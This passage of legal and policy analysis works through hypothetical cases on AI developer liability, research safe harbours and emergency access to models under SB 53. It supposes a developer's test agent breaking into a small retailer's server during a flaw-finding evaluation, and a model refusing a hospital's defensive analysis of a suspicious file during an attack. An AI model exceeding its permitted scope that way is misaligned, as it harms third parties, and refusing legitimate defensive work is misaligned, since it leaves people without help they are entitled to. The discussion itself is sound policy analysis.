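In the second case, a developer's test agent reaches an outside system. Suppose the developer is measuring how well the agent finds software flaws, and the agent breaks into a small retailer's server. The exclusion for tests ends at that moment, whatever the developer was measuring. The developer has to report the break-in, but pays no civil penalty if it does so promptly and honestly. It should also have to tell the retailer, which can still sue.

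The developer might claim the research safe harbour as well, since it was looking for security flaws. That claim should fail if the developer ran the agent with weak containment and nobody watching, because it did not take reasonable care to avoid harm. A court would find the case harder if the developer had taken every sensible precaution and stopped the agent within minutes. Even then, the safe harbour should only prevent prosecution and should still let the retailer sue for damages, because the retailer never agreed to take part in the test.

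In the third case, a man who calls himself an independent researcher copies 50,000 customers' conversations from an AI company and asks for a $200,000 "consulting fee" to keep quiet. He took far more data than he needed and made a threat, so he fails two conditions whatever his motives. The company can close his account and prosecutors can charge him.

A more careful criminal would be harder to deal with. If the company catches him on his second day, when he has opened only one conversation and the seven days are not yet up, he can say that he was about to report the flaw. The logs may help to rebut this, for instance if they show that he searched for customers' bank details. Without such evidence, he may escape punishment, though he would not yet have carried out the crime he planned. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring researchers to register their plans beforehand, but people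 find many flaws by accident, and the rule would leave honest finders without a registered plan unprotected.

In the fourth case, a hospital's security team is responding to a cyberattack at two in the morning. It uploads a suspicious file to a model, which refuses to analyse it. SB 53 gives the hospital no right to an answer. Under an access duty with a four-hour emergency deadline, the developer could call the hospital on a number it already had, confirm the request and open one account for 48 hours. The developer would log all activity on the account and could close it immediately if the team began asking how to attack someone else.

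Four hours may still be too long, since ransomware can spread through a network in less. The hospital should apply before it needs the access, and keep an open-weight model on its own machines in case the developer refuses or attackers have taken over the hospital's account. Volunteers who maintain free software at home have no switchboard that the developer can call to verify them. A national cybersecurity agency or a software foundation could vouch for them in advance, and the law should require developers to accept that as evidence of identity.
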